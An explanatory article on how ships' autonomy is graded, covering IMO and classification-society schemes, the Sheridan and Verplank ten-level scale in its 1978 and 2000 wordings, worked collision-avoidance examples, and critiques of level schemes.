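# Levels of autonomy for ships and the Sheridan and Verplank scale

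## What does it mean to grade a ship's autonomy?

A level of autonomy for a ship is a category in a scheme that describes how people and automatic systems share the work of running the ship. Research projects, classification societies and regulators have drawn up such schemes. Some draw on a 1978 list in which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten ways for a human and a computer to share a decision. Others also consider whether anyone is on board. The schemes range from manual operation to full autonomy, but two of them can place the same ship at quite different levels because they grade different things.

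### The watch, and what machines already do

On a conventional merchant ship, one officer at a time is in charge of the navigational watch. *Standards regarding watchkeeping*, a chapter of the international STCW Code on seafarers' training and watchkeeping (in its 2010 text), makes that officer primarily responsible for safe navigation and for obeying the collision regulations. The work is mostly looking and checking. The officer makes sure somebody keeps a proper lookout, checks course, speed and position at frequent intervals, takes compass bearings of approaching ships, and uses the radar in congested waters or poor visibility. If traffic causes concern, the officer calls the master (the captain), but must not hesitate to use the helm, the engines or the whistle in the meantime. The officer stays on the bridge, which must never be left unattended.

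Machines already do much of this work. An autopilot holds a heading, a radar plotter tracks other ships and calculates how close each will pass, and alarms sound when a ship comes too close or equipment fails. Most bridge systems today include some decision support, and officers of the watch rely on it, according to *Learning to Swim*, a paper on grading ship autonomy. The watchkeeping standards allow all this equipment but require the officer to check regularly that the autopilot is steering the correct course and to test it manually at least once a watch. They also describe it as "highly dangerous" for an officer using automatic steering to be without help and have to break off the lookout to take emergency action.

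The rules for the engine room are looser. Engineers may leave the machinery spaces unattended for periods, provided that a duty engineer is on call and immediately available, and the bridge has controls and alarms for the empty engine room. So an ordinary ship with a full crew already runs one function (a ship task such as engine control, voyage planning or collision avoidance) unattended and another under constant watch. Anyone giving the whole ship a single grade has to blend these two levels of supervision or pick one.

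### Who wants a label, and why

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) and classification societies write most of the rules that a ship has to meet. The IMO is the United Nations agency through which governments negotiate treaties on ship safety, collision avoidance and seafarers' training. Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and Japan's ClassNK, set technical rules for ships and certify that they comply. The country that registers a ship, known as the flag state, is responsible for inspecting and certifying it; the IMO does neither. The flag state may delegate this work to an organisation it recognises, usually a classification society. Under the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a voluntary code for cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, either the flag state or an organisation it recognises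 issues the certificate.

The IMO developed its treaties on the assumption that every ship would have at least a minimum crew on board. Before changing anything, it had to find out which provisions would still work without a crew. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* describes how the organisation reviewed its treaties against ships with "varying degrees of automation". For this review, it sorted ships into four "degrees of autonomy".

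Designers and owners want a way to specify an order in writing. When Lloyd's Register published its autonomy levels in July 2016, the stated benefit was that builders, equipment makers and owners could specify accurately how much autonomy they wanted, according to Maritime London's *LR defines ‘autonomy levels’ for ship design and operation* (2016). Luis Benito, the society's head of innovation strategy and research, cited classification, regulation and the market as the drivers, in Offshore Energy's *LR Presents Ship Autonomy Classification Scale*. Surveyors must test a system against a written claim about it, so they need its terms to keep the same meaning. For this reason, *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024), which the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) submitted to the IMO, includes a glossary.

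An insurer needs to know what could go wrong and who would be at fault. On a ship that depends heavily on technology, software, bad data, a mechanical breakdown or an operator's mistake may cause an accident. The law firm HFW argues in *Autonomous ships successfully navigating through the shallows* that insurers will therefore have to consider a ship's particular degree of autonomy. The firm adds that this degree may change during a voyage, which complicates the assessment.

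The IMO drew up its four degrees of autonomy to sort treaty provisions, not to classify ships in service. Yet shipowners are now asked to state a vessel's "degree of autonomy" on some declarations, and Crossley (2026), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, reported for the marine insurer West that this has confused owners of conventional ships. The lowest degree describes a ship with automated processes, decision support and seafarers on board, which on a quick reading fits much of the world fleet. Crossley advises owners of conventional ships to write "Not applicable".

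### Automation, autonomy, remote control and an empty bridge

Technical vocabulary distinguishes an autonomous ship from a ship with nobody on it, though everyday speech treats them as the same. *Ships and marine technology* (2022), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines equipment as automatic if it can function without human control under specified conditions. For the equipment to be autonomous, somebody must also have designed and verified it to run under those conditions without human assistance. The machinery may be identical in both cases, but the design and verification give the crew or operator good reason to leave autonomous equipment unattended.

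Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, work this through with a single autopilot:

- On an empty stretch of sea, where the operator knows that no collision is possible for a sufficient time ahead, the autopilot is autonomous with respect to safe sailing.
- Among other ships and obstacles, with an officer continuously judging whether it is still safe to carry on, it is merely automatic.
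- Among the same obstacles, but connected to an anti-collision radar that alerts the operator early enough to act, it is autonomous again until the alert goes off.

The autopilot does the same thing each time. Rødseth and Wennersberg conclude that autonomy is either present or absent for a given process under given conditions, and cannot come in levels. They concede that their definitions leave some ambiguity. For instance, the autopilot counts as autonomous on the empty sea only because a person has already established that the sea is empty. Still, the example shows why ISO advises writers to avoid using "autonomous" on its own and to state which process, period or conditions they mean.

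Under remote control, a person operates some or all of the ship's functions from outside it, typically from a remote operations centre on land. This requires a good data link and good cameras but need not involve any autonomy. Crewing is the simplest of the four ideas, but its terms are easy to confuse. In the ISO vocabulary, an uncrewed ship has no crew on board, while an unmanned ship has no humans on board. A ferry carrying passengers but no crew would therefore be uncrewed but not unmanned.

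These properties combine fairly freely. A ship can be uncrewed but have no autonomy in its navigation, because a person ashore makes every steering decision, and a fully crewed ship can steer itself. In Japan's MEGURI 2040 programme, five consortia ran trials on commercial routes with a tourism boat, coastal container ships and large ferries. The ships navigated from berth to berth and automatically avoided other vessels, including working fishing boats, while seafarers on board supervised, according to ClassNK's *Towards MASS social implementation* (2023). *Learning to Swim* describes the B ZERO project, which aims for a bridge that needs no watch for eight hours at a stretch on a crewed ship.

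The IMO defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. The preamble to the MASS Code narrows this definition, which would otherwise cover any ship with an autopilot. Enhanced automation alone does not qualify. The technology must be autonomous or remotely operated, and it must augment or replace functions that the crew on board would otherwise perform. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), few fully crewless or remotely operated ships exist so far, though trials are increasing.

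### A crossing on the open sea

The word "steers" covers several jobs, whether a person or a system is steering. Automation researchers divide a task into four stages: noticing what is there (information acquisition), working out what it means (information analysis), choosing what to do (decision), and doing it (action).

A cargo ship is on the open sea in clear daylight. A second ship, also under engine power, approaches from starboard, the right-hand side. Rule 15 of the collision regulations, summarised in IMO's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)*, covers crossing situations. The ship that has the other on her starboard side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead, so the cargo ship must give way. The second ship must keep her course and speed, though she may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent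 that the cargo ship is not taking appropriate action.

Suppose that the cargo ship detects the other at 8 nautical miles and that the distance between them shrinks at 24 knots (nautical miles per hour). Two ships on a collision course at right angles, each making about 17 knots, would close at roughly that rate. Suppose also that the turn must begin by the time they are 3 miles apart. The time available is then

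$$\frac{8 - 3}{24}\ \text{hours} = 12.5\ \text{minutes}.$$

If neither ship did anything, they would meet 20 minutes after detection.

These numbers are illustrative. The rules set no distance for the turn. They require a ship that must give way to take "early and substantial action", and any action must come in ample time, according to NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, an official American edition. Another master might well insist on turning at 4 miles. The result also depends heavily on the detection range. Rødseth (2022), in *Who will be first*, compared cars with ships and put a ship's obstacle detection range at 6,000 metres, or about 3.2 nautical miles. A cargo ship that first detected the other vessel at that distance would have about 36 seconds before the 3-mile mark instead of 12.5 minutes.

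Either a person or a system can carry out each stage of the crossing:

| Stage | What has to happen | Done by a person | Done by a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Detect the other ship and keep measuring her bearing and distance | Lookout by eye and ear, compass bearings | Radar and cameras |
| Analysis | Establish that there is a risk of collision and that the cargo ship must give way | Compare successive bearings, apply the rules | Calculate the closest approach, classify the encounter |
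| Decision | Choose a turn, a change of speed or both | Officer's judgement | Avoidance software selects a manoeuvre |
| Action | Carry out the manoeuvre | Hand on the helm | Autopilot takes up the new heading |

The analysis takes time even when it is easy. Under Rule 7 of *COLREG* (2026), the current edition of the regulations, risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change, and nobody can tell that from a single bearing. If the officer spends three minutes on bearings, 9.5 minutes remain for everything else. The alteration decided on should be large enough for the other ship to notice it readily, by eye or by radar, and it must not create a new close encounter with a third vessel. Acquisition and analysis continue throughout the action, because the ship must keep checking that the manoeuvre is working until the other vessel is "finally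 past and clear".

On an ordinary bridge today, people and machines already share the stages. The radar and the lookout both gather information, the plotter does some of the analysis, the officer decides, and the autopilot may well carry out the turn on the officer's order. If collision-avoidance software took over the decision and nothing else changed, the ship would look the same from outside and have the same people on board.

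A short label for such a ship might describe who does the work, which would have to cover all four stages. It might instead describe where the responsible person is, whether on the bridge, asleep in a cabin or in a remote operations centre, or how soon that person must respond when the system calls for help. Rødseth and Wennersberg hold that location matters only because it changes the response time. That seems a little too simple, since a person ashore also depends on a data link and cannot step outside to look, but their figures show how much the response time matters. They think an operator ashore could very likely take over safely within a minute of an alert, an opinion based partly on experiments with car drivers. For a crew that has gone to bed with no backup ashore, they suggest something like 20 minutes. In the crossing, an operator ashore alerted ten minutes after detection still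 has time to turn the ship, while a sleeping crew alerted at the moment of detection is ready to take control just as the two ships meet.

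## What do Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels say?

The ten-level scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a 188-page report about robot arms and small uncrewed submarines. It reviews what engineers then knew about working under water from a distance, including undersea tasks, sensors, control stations, programming languages and the performance of human operators. Sheridan and Verplank wrote it at the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work there on undersea supervisory control, according to a report from the US Navy's Naval Ocean Systems Center. Sheridan and Verplank's abstract mentions the "relative roles of human and computer" but not a scale of levels.

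### Why the question came up under water

A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person operates from somewhere else. In the simplest kind, the person watches a screen and moves a stick, and the arm copies the hand. This works well as long as pictures and commands arrive almost at once, which they often don't at sea. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which carries little data and travels at about 1,500 metres per second. If the vehicle is 3,000 metres down, the operator sees the result of a command no sooner than

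$$\frac{2 \times 3000}{1500} = 4\ \text{seconds}$$

after giving it, even if the picture itself takes no time to send. An operator who has to wait four seconds to see what each command did tends to overshoot. The safe alternative is to move a little, wait, look and move again, which is slow.

One remedy is to keep the operator in manual control and improve the display. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed laying a "predictor" over slow-scan video or sonar images to show the operator where the vehicle is heading before the next image arrives. In his simulations, the predictor let people control the vehicle well under conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible.

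The other remedy is supervisory control, in which a person instructs and monitors a computer and the computer closes the control loop. A control loop is a repeated cycle of measuring, comparing the measurement with a target, and correcting. An officer steering by hand closes the loop by reading the compass and moving the helm. When the autopilot is on, it closes the loop, and the officer sets the heading and occasionally checks that the ship is keeping to it.

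Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, drew this as one loop inside another. The inner loop connects the computer to the thing it controls, and the outer loop connects the person to the computer. Designers can also split the computer in two, with one part next to the person and the other next to the arm or vehicle. Only instructions and reports then have to cross the slow or delayed link between the two parts, and the fast corrections stay at the far end. Sheridan compared the machines at the far end to "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots". He gave the supervisor six jobs: planning, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring it, noticing when it has finished or failed, intervening, and learning from experience.

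T. L. Brooks, a thesis student at the MIT laboratory, developed a system of this kind in the late 1970s. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator guides the arm through the motion and stores a short program. The arm grips the nut, gives it half a turn and pulls. If the pull meets more than a set resistance, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm lets go and starts again. If it meets less, the nut is free and the operator gets control back. At any point the operator can press a stop button or take over by pulling on the control stick.

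In this example, a person has decided that the nut should come off, and the computer decides on every pass whether it has. Fully autonomous undersea robots could not be built at the time, and direct control was often too slow. Engineers therefore had to choose something in between for each decision, and Sheridan and Verplank's list named the options.

### The list in its 1978 and 2000 wordings

Maritime papers usually copy a later version of the list, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Sheridan co-wrote both versions, but they differ in substance as well as style. The table condenses both. Reprints of the 1978 list vary slightly, so the middle column follows the form that later authors usually give.

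| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | Computer offers no help; human takes all decisions and actions |
| 2 | Computer helps by working out the options | Computer offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow | Computer narrows the alternatives down to a few |
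| 4 | Computer selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out | Computer suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | Computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Computer selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it | Computer allows the human a restricted time to veto, then acts |
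| 7 | Computer does the whole job and necessarily tells the human what it did | Computer acts, then necessarily informs the human |
| 8 | Computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked | Computer informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Computer does the whole job and tells the human if it decides the human should know | Computer informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Computer does the whole job if it decides the job should be done, and tells the human if it decides the human should know | Computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

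Level 1 of the 1978 list already includes a computer. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) likewise describes the lowest levels of that list as ones where a human carries out the whole process until the computer takes over to implement the decision. PetroWiki, an online encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, prints a "revised" wording in which the human does everything "except for actual operation by machine". Including a computer at level 1 makes sense for a report on supervisory control, where the person already works through a computer and the question is how much of the decision-making to hand over. In the 2000 version, level 1 has no computer, so the human also performs the action.

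The change affects how ordinary ships are classified. An officer who chooses a turn unaided and dials the new heading into the autopilot is at level 1 of the 1978 list. Read strictly, the 2000 list has no level for this officer. Level 1 doesn't fit because the officer does not personally take every action, and level 2 doesn't fit because the officer gets no advice. Most readers would still put the ship at level 1, probably rightly, but they would be using the 1978 definition.

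In the 1978 version, the computer at level 10 also decides whether the job should be done at all, which it doesn't do at level 9. It may still report to the human if it chooses. In the 2000 version, the computer "decides everything" and ignores the human, and the decision whether to do the job is no longer listed separately. "Ignoring" could mean that the computer never consults anybody, or that it would carry on even if somebody ordered it to stop. The difference would matter to a shipowner, because neither version mentions an emergency stop.

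Levels 3 and 4 also changed. A screen that lists several manoeuvres and marks one as recommended is at level 3 on the 1978 scale. In the 2000 version, showing the full list is level 2 and recommending a single manoeuvre is level 4. Level 6 originally gave the human "plenty of time" to stop the computer's action, but the 2000 version allows only a "restricted" time.

### The steps inside each level

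Sheridan and Verplank built their levels from steps that either the human or the computer can take: getting the options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the other about it. Listing who takes each step at each level shows which step changes from one level to the next.

| Level (1978) | Gets the options | Selects | Human's consent | Starts the action | Tells the human afterwards |
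|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Human | Given by selecting | Human | – |
| 2 | Computer | Human | Given by selecting | Human | – |
| 3 | Computer | Human, after a suggestion | Given by selecting | Human | – |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Given by acting | Human | – |
| 5 | Computer | Computer | Must say yes | Computer | – |
| 6 | Computer | Computer | May say no | Computer | – |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | None | Computer | Always |
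| 8 | Computer | Computer | None | Computer | If asked |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | None | Computer | If it decides to |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | None, even to doing the job | Computer | If it decides to |

The scale therefore ranks different things at different levels. The computer's advice increases up to level 4, levels 5 and 6 differ in how the human consents, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in how the computer reports to the human. The numbers rank the levels but do not measure how far apart they are. Moving from level 4 to 5 saves the human from starting an action they have already accepted, while moving from 5 to 6 changes what happens when the human does nothing.

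Even the order of the levels is open to question near the top. At level 8 the computer reports only when asked, so an officer asleep in a cabin learns nothing. At level 9 the computer decides whether to report, and it might wake the officer. The sleeping officer may therefore be better informed at level 9, despite having lost the right to an answer. Sheridan and Verplank rank the levels by who controls the information rather than by how much of it the human receives.

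### The levels in the crossing

In the crossing example, the risk of collision is established three minutes after detection. The ships are then 6.8 miles apart, and the cargo ship has 9.5 minutes before it must begin its turn, when they will be 3 miles apart. Suppose radar and lookout gather the information and the autopilot carries out any turn, so that only the decision varies.

At level 1, the officer thinks of the possible manoeuvres, picks a turn of 40 degrees to starboard and sets the autopilot. At level 2, the software produces the options, perhaps a turn of 30 degrees, a turn of 60 degrees and a reduction in speed, and the officer picks one. In PetroWiki's wording, the human asks for these options, but an officer who has not noticed the other ship will not ask. At level 3, the software also recommends one of the options. At level 4, the software offers a single manoeuvre, and the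 officer either carries it out or has to work out an alternative without help.

At level 5 the software proposes the 40-degree turn and waits. The officer presses a button to accept, and the autopilot starts turning the ship. The officer saves a few seconds compared with level 4.

At level 6 the software announces that it will turn the ship unless somebody objects. The designer has to choose how long the officer gets. If the window lasts $w$ minutes, the turn begins $3 + w$ minutes after detection, and an officer who objects at the last moment has

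$$9.5 - w\ \text{minutes}$$

to find something better before the 3-mile mark. A two-minute window starts the turn at 6 miles and leaves 7.5 minutes for a second plan. A nine-minute window gives the officer far longer to think, but a late objection then leaves 30 seconds. So "plenty of time to stop it" cannot simply mean as much time as possible. (How much time a supervisor really needs is a question for experiments.)

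At levels 7, 8 and 9 the ship turns as soon as the software has chosen the manoeuvre, and the levels differ only in what the officer is told. At level 7 the software always reports the turn. At level 8 it reports the turn only if the officer asks, perhaps after noticing the ship heel. At level 9 it decides whether to report the turn. A designer might program it to leave out routine turns and report those made when the other ship behaves oddly, in which case the officer depends on the designer's idea of what counts as odd.

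Level 10 in the 1978 wording fits this task oddly because the computer would also decide whether to avoid the other ship, which the collision regulations already settle. The level is easier to imagine in the 2000 wording, where the ship turns without consulting the officer or reporting to anyone.

### What happens if nobody answers

If the officer does not respond, having collapsed or being busy with a fire, the ten levels produce only two outcomes. The ship holds its course at levels 1 to 5 and turns at levels 6 to 10.

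Level 5 is an approval arrangement, in which the system acts only if a human says yes. Level 6 is a veto arrangement, in which it acts unless a human says no in time. With an attentive officer, both give the same result, because the officer accepts good proposals and rejects bad ones. They differ when the officer doesn't respond. Silence might mean that the officer has considered the proposal or never saw it, and the system can't distinguish the two, so it always holds off at level 5 and always acts at level 6. If the ship turns under approval, the record shows that somebody pressed the button, whereas a turn under veto is no evidence that anyone was looking.

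Which default is safer depends on how often the system is wrong and what each mistake costs. Let $q$ be the probability that a proposed turn is a mistake, $T$ the cost of making a mistaken turn, and $H$ the cost of holding course when the ship should have turned. If the officer is silent, the expected cost is $qT$ under veto and $(1-q)H$ under approval. Veto is the better default when

$$qT < (1-q)H.$$

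If one proposed turn in a hundred is a mistake, approval is better only if a mistaken turn does more than 99 times as much harm as a missed one. This seems unlikely in the crossing, where holding on may end in a collision unless the other ship manoeuvres, whereas an unnecessary turn in open water wastes a little time and fuel. Close to rocks or a third vessel, $T$ could be as large as $H$, and the quality of the proposals would matter much more. For an underwater arm about to cut a cable, approval is better because waiting does almost no harm and a wrong cut may be irreparable.

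How often the officer stays silent does not appear in the inequality, so drowsiness makes the choice of default more important without changing which default is better. But this relies on the officer being equally attentive under both arrangements, and equally likely to miss good and bad proposals. An officer who has to press a button for every turn may watch more closely than one who can let the countdown run out, or may get into the habit of pressing it without looking.

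The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a US classification society, put one of its own dividing lines at exactly this point. It sorted "Sheridan's levels of automation", in the 2000 wording, into four groups, which the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reproduces:

| ABS group | Ten-level scale | What the group contains |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | No computer help |
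| Smart | 2–5 | Advice, and action after approval |
| Semi-autonomy | 6–7 | Action unless vetoed, and action followed by a report |
| Autonomy | 8–10 | Action with a report on request, at the computer's discretion, or not at all |

The line between "smart" and "semi-autonomy" is well placed because it separates ships that wait for a person from ships that don't. The line between "semi-autonomy" and "autonomy" is harder to defend. At both levels 7 and 8, the computer makes and carries out decisions alone, but ABS calls only level 8 "autonomy" because the computer reports its decisions only if asked. ABS also describes its semi-autonomous group as "human in the loop", a phrase more often used for systems in which a human must take part in each decision, which levels 6 and 7 don't require.

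### What the list was for

In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a much later book, Sheridan explains that he and Verplank wanted the list to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the list gave designers no guidance on how to use it, and he replies that the original paper was never meant to provide any. Canellas and Haga (2020) also quote him as saying that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". He was recalling this decades later, after much criticism, but his account fits the 1978 abstract, which presents the report as a review and ends with the need for more research.

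A higher level therefore does not imply that a ship is safer, more modern or more capable. A ship at level 7 might have much cruder software than a ship at level 4. The levels also don't measure how difficult a decision is. A computer that switches on a bilge pump and then reports it is at level 7, and so is a computer that steers a tanker through the Singapore Strait and reports each turn after making it.

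The list also describes one decision at a time. The 2000 table keeps this restriction in its title, which MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* gives as "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection", and Parasuraman and his co-authors treated the gathering and analysis of information separately. Later writers have often dropped the restriction. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) presents a "Sheridan Scale for Autonomy", which replaces "automation" with "autonomy" and grades a vehicle instead of describing how a decision is shared. Its lowest level is an entirely human-controlled "entity", and its highest is a "fully intelligent entity" operating without human supervision.

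On a real ship, the level depends on the decision. Suppose the officer in the crossing approves the 40-degree turn at level 5. The autopilot then chooses a rudder angle, reduces it as the bow comes round, and applies opposite rudder to stop the swing. None of this needs approval, and the officer can read the rudder angle off a dial if interested, so these choices are at about level 8. Meanwhile, the master has planned the voyage on a chart at level 1. A builder who promises "a level 5 ship" has not said which decision that describes or whether the number comes from the 1978 list or the 2000 one.

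## Can one number describe how work is shared?

Suppose the builder adds that the number comes from the 1978 list and refers to the choice of manoeuvre in collision avoidance. The buyer then knows that the software will propose a turn and wait for an officer to accept it. But the system is at level 5 whether the officer has been watching the other ship for several minutes or learns of it only when the proposal appears.

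Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2000 by assigning a separate level of automation to each of the four stages of a task: acquisition, analysis, decision and action. A system therefore has four levels instead of one. The model extends the 1978 list, which starts only when somebody has to come up with options.

### What automation means at each stage

The four stages follow a simple account of how a person handles information. Parasuraman and his co-authors acknowledged that this greatly simplifies human thought, since people perceive, think and act at the same time, but they wanted categories that engineers could use. The table gives their definitions with examples from a ship's bridge.

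| Stage | What it covers | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Sensing and registering data | A motor sweeps the radar antenna, and the officer sees every echo | The system filters the data and shows only the contacts it has selected |
| Analysis | Drawing inferences from the data | The plotter extends another ship's track a few minutes ahead | The system combines course, speed, distance and the rules into one assessment |
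| Decision | Choosing among alternatives | The officer thinks of the options and picks one | The software picks one and goes ahead without asking |
| Action | Carrying out the choice | The officer turns the wheel by hand | The autopilot performs the whole manoeuvre |

Acquisition also has a middle setting, in which the system organises the data without hiding any. It might list contacts in order of urgency or highlight the nearest one. An officer who distrusts the highlighting can still look at the other contacts, but can't look at one that a filter has removed. A designer who wants a less cluttered screen may go from organising contacts to hiding some without thinking of it as more automation.

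The ten levels describe a choice between alternatives, and most of them make little sense for acquisition. At level 5 a radar would need the operator's approval before registering an echo, and at level 6 it would report the echo and allow time for the operator to object. The 2000 model therefore describes acquisition by how the data are sorted and filtered, and action by how much a person still does by hand. As a result, a 6 for acquisition has no agreed meaning and can't be compared with a 6 for action. Later summaries tend to leave out this difficulty. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a scale from 1 to 10 that developers can apply to each of the four kinds of task.

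### Choosing a profile

The model also came with a procedure for designers. They decide which stages to automate, choose a provisional level for each, and then check the result against two sets of criteria. The primary criteria concern the person who has to work with the system:

- *Mental workload.* Automatic plotting spares the officer a good deal of arithmetic, but a system that needs constant attention and data entry can take up more effort than it saves.
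- *Situation awareness*, meaning knowledge of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. An officer who no longer tracks other ships may not know where they are.
- *Complacency.* If the system is nearly always right, the officer may stop checking it.
- *Skill degradation.* An officer who never chooses a manoeuvre may get worse at choosing one.

The secondary criteria include the reliability of the automation, the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and how easily the system fits with the other equipment. If the provisional profile does badly on any of these, the designer changes a level and checks again.

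For air traffic control, Parasuraman and his co-authors recommended a high level of automation in acquisition and analysis, provided that the equipment proved reliable, and would also accept a high level for decisions with little at stake. For risky decisions, they wanted the computer to suggest an action but not carry it out, which is level 4 in their wording. An approval button for avoiding collisions at sea would be one step higher, at level 5, though there is usually more time to decide on a ship in open water than when two aircraft are converging.

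The procedure includes no way to weigh the criteria against each other, so two competent designers could agree that a filtered display lowers both workload and awareness and still choose different displays. The abstract of the 2000 paper refers to "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate. That seems too strong, and the criteria work better as a checklist.

### Ten thousand profiles

If each of the four stages had ten levels, a single function such as collision avoidance could have

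$$10^4 = 10{,}000$$

different profiles. Fixing the decision at level 5 would still leave $10^3 = 1{,}000$ of them. These totals are only rough, because acquisition does not have ten agreed levels and many of the combinations could not work. Software cannot choose a turn on the basis of bearings that only the officer knows, for instance, unless somebody enters them.

A much coarser system still produces more profiles than anyone would want to name. If the only settings are "human", "system" and "both", four stages give $3^4 = 81$ combinations. Bureau Veritas, a French classification society, used roughly these settings in its 2019 guidelines on autonomous shipping. The National Academies reproduce its table, which comes to this:

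| Category | Acquisition | Analysis | Authority to decide | Starts the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0, human operated | Both | Human | Human | Human |
| A1, human directed | System | Both | Human | Human |
| A2, human delegated | System | System | Human | System |
| A3, human supervised | System | System | System | System |
| A4, full automation | System | System | System | System |

The five categories use only four of the 81 combinations, because A3 and A4 have the same entries. At A3 the system always informs a human of its decisions and actions, but at A4 only in an emergency. Levels 7 and 9 of the ten-level scale differ in a similar way.

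In the table, the system also takes over functions in a fixed order: acquisition, analysis, starting the action, and finally authority to decide. This order is plausible for new ships, but existing ships don't always follow it. On the ordinary bridge described earlier, people and machines share both acquisition and analysis. A0 doesn't fit because the plotter does some of the analysis, and A1 doesn't fit because the lookout does some of the acquisition. A surveyor could presumably choose either one without much harm, but the most common arrangement at sea still falls between the two lowest categories.

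### Two ships at level 5

Two hypothetical cargo ships, *Alder* and *Birch*, each face the crossing described earlier. On each ship, the software proposes the 40-degree turn three minutes after detection, and the autopilot makes the turn once the officer accepts, so they have the same levels for decision and action.

On *Alder*, the officer and a lookout watch the sea, and the radar screen shows every echo. The officer has taken bearings of the other ship and selected it on the plotter, which calculates how close the two ships will pass. The officer therefore already knows about the crossing when the proposal arrives. On *Birch*, the system merges radar and camera data, removes whatever it classes as harmless and itself determines which encounters carry a risk. The officer, who has been doing paperwork, hears an alarm and sees the other ship, the words "give way" and the proposed turn all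 at once.

*Alder*'s officer only has to compare the turn with a picture of the traffic that is already familiar. *Birch*'s officer can either trust the system or start from the beginning. If checking the bearings takes another three minutes, 6.5 of the 9.5 minutes remain before the turn must begin, which is plenty. But suppose *Birch*'s system were set to raise the alarm only when the other ship was 4 miles away. The officer would then have

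$$\frac{4 - 3}{24}\ \text{hours} = 2.5\ \text{minutes}$$

before the 3-mile mark, less time than the check takes. The officer could still press the button but could not find out first whether that was wise.

The difference matters more when the system is wrong. Suppose that a small wooden fishing boat lies to starboard, in the water that a 40-degree turn would take the ship into. Suppose also that the sensors miss such a boat once in 100 encounters, and that a person keeping a lookout misses it once in 10. If the two kinds of miss are independent, the chance that both happen on *Alder* is

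$$0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or one in 1,000. On *Birch*, the officer compares the proposal with a screen that doesn't show the boat, and the turn looks correct. The chance of an approved turn towards the boat remains one in 100. The figures are invented, and the real advantage would be smaller because haze that hides a boat from a camera also hides it from a lookout. But approval on *Birch* confirms only that the proposal agrees with the screen, while approval on *Alder* also compares it with the sea.

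*Alder* isn't necessarily the safer ship. On a dark night, a good thermal camera may find boats that no lookout would see. The watchkeeping standards would also require *Birch*'s officer to keep a proper lookout, whatever the screen showed. A profile at least lets a buyer or surveyor see that the two officers are in different positions, which "Level 5" alone does not.

### Does the work divide cleanly?

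A profile divides work more finely than a single level, but it still assigns each stage to the human, the system or some mixture of the two. Engineers have thought about work this way since at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". *Modeling Human–System Interaction* reproduces the list, in which people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds and exercising judgement, and machines are better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly. Sheridan considers it "obviously out of date", since sensors and computers have overtaken people in several of these abilities. Critics of levels object to dividing work between human and machine at all, however good the list is.

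In a 2012 report on military autonomy, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged levels of autonomy an unproductive basis for planning development. It objected that people took levels to mean that a computer takes over a complete task and that a vehicle stays at one level. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, which Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues wrote in response to the report, examined what they saw as widespread misconceptions, including the idea that autonomy has a single dimension.

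The argument peaked in 2018 in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue was prompted by a worry that research on how people work with automation was falling behind the development of automated cars, trucks and drones. David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop levels of automation in the 1990s, opened the issue with a critical review, and his position was milder than some of the replies. He accepted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but he wanted to make the levels more detailed by describing how people respond to each one.

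One complaint was that the automated functions of real equipment do not fall into a single order. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had written fixed levels of automation into their policies for pilots. After some experience, several of the airlines concluded that the levels assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer in different combinations, and the airlines rewrote their policies to let them choose whichever combination suited the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning also recount a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling at which a speaker presented the 1978 list and a later one and asked whether anyone found the idea useful, and nobody did.

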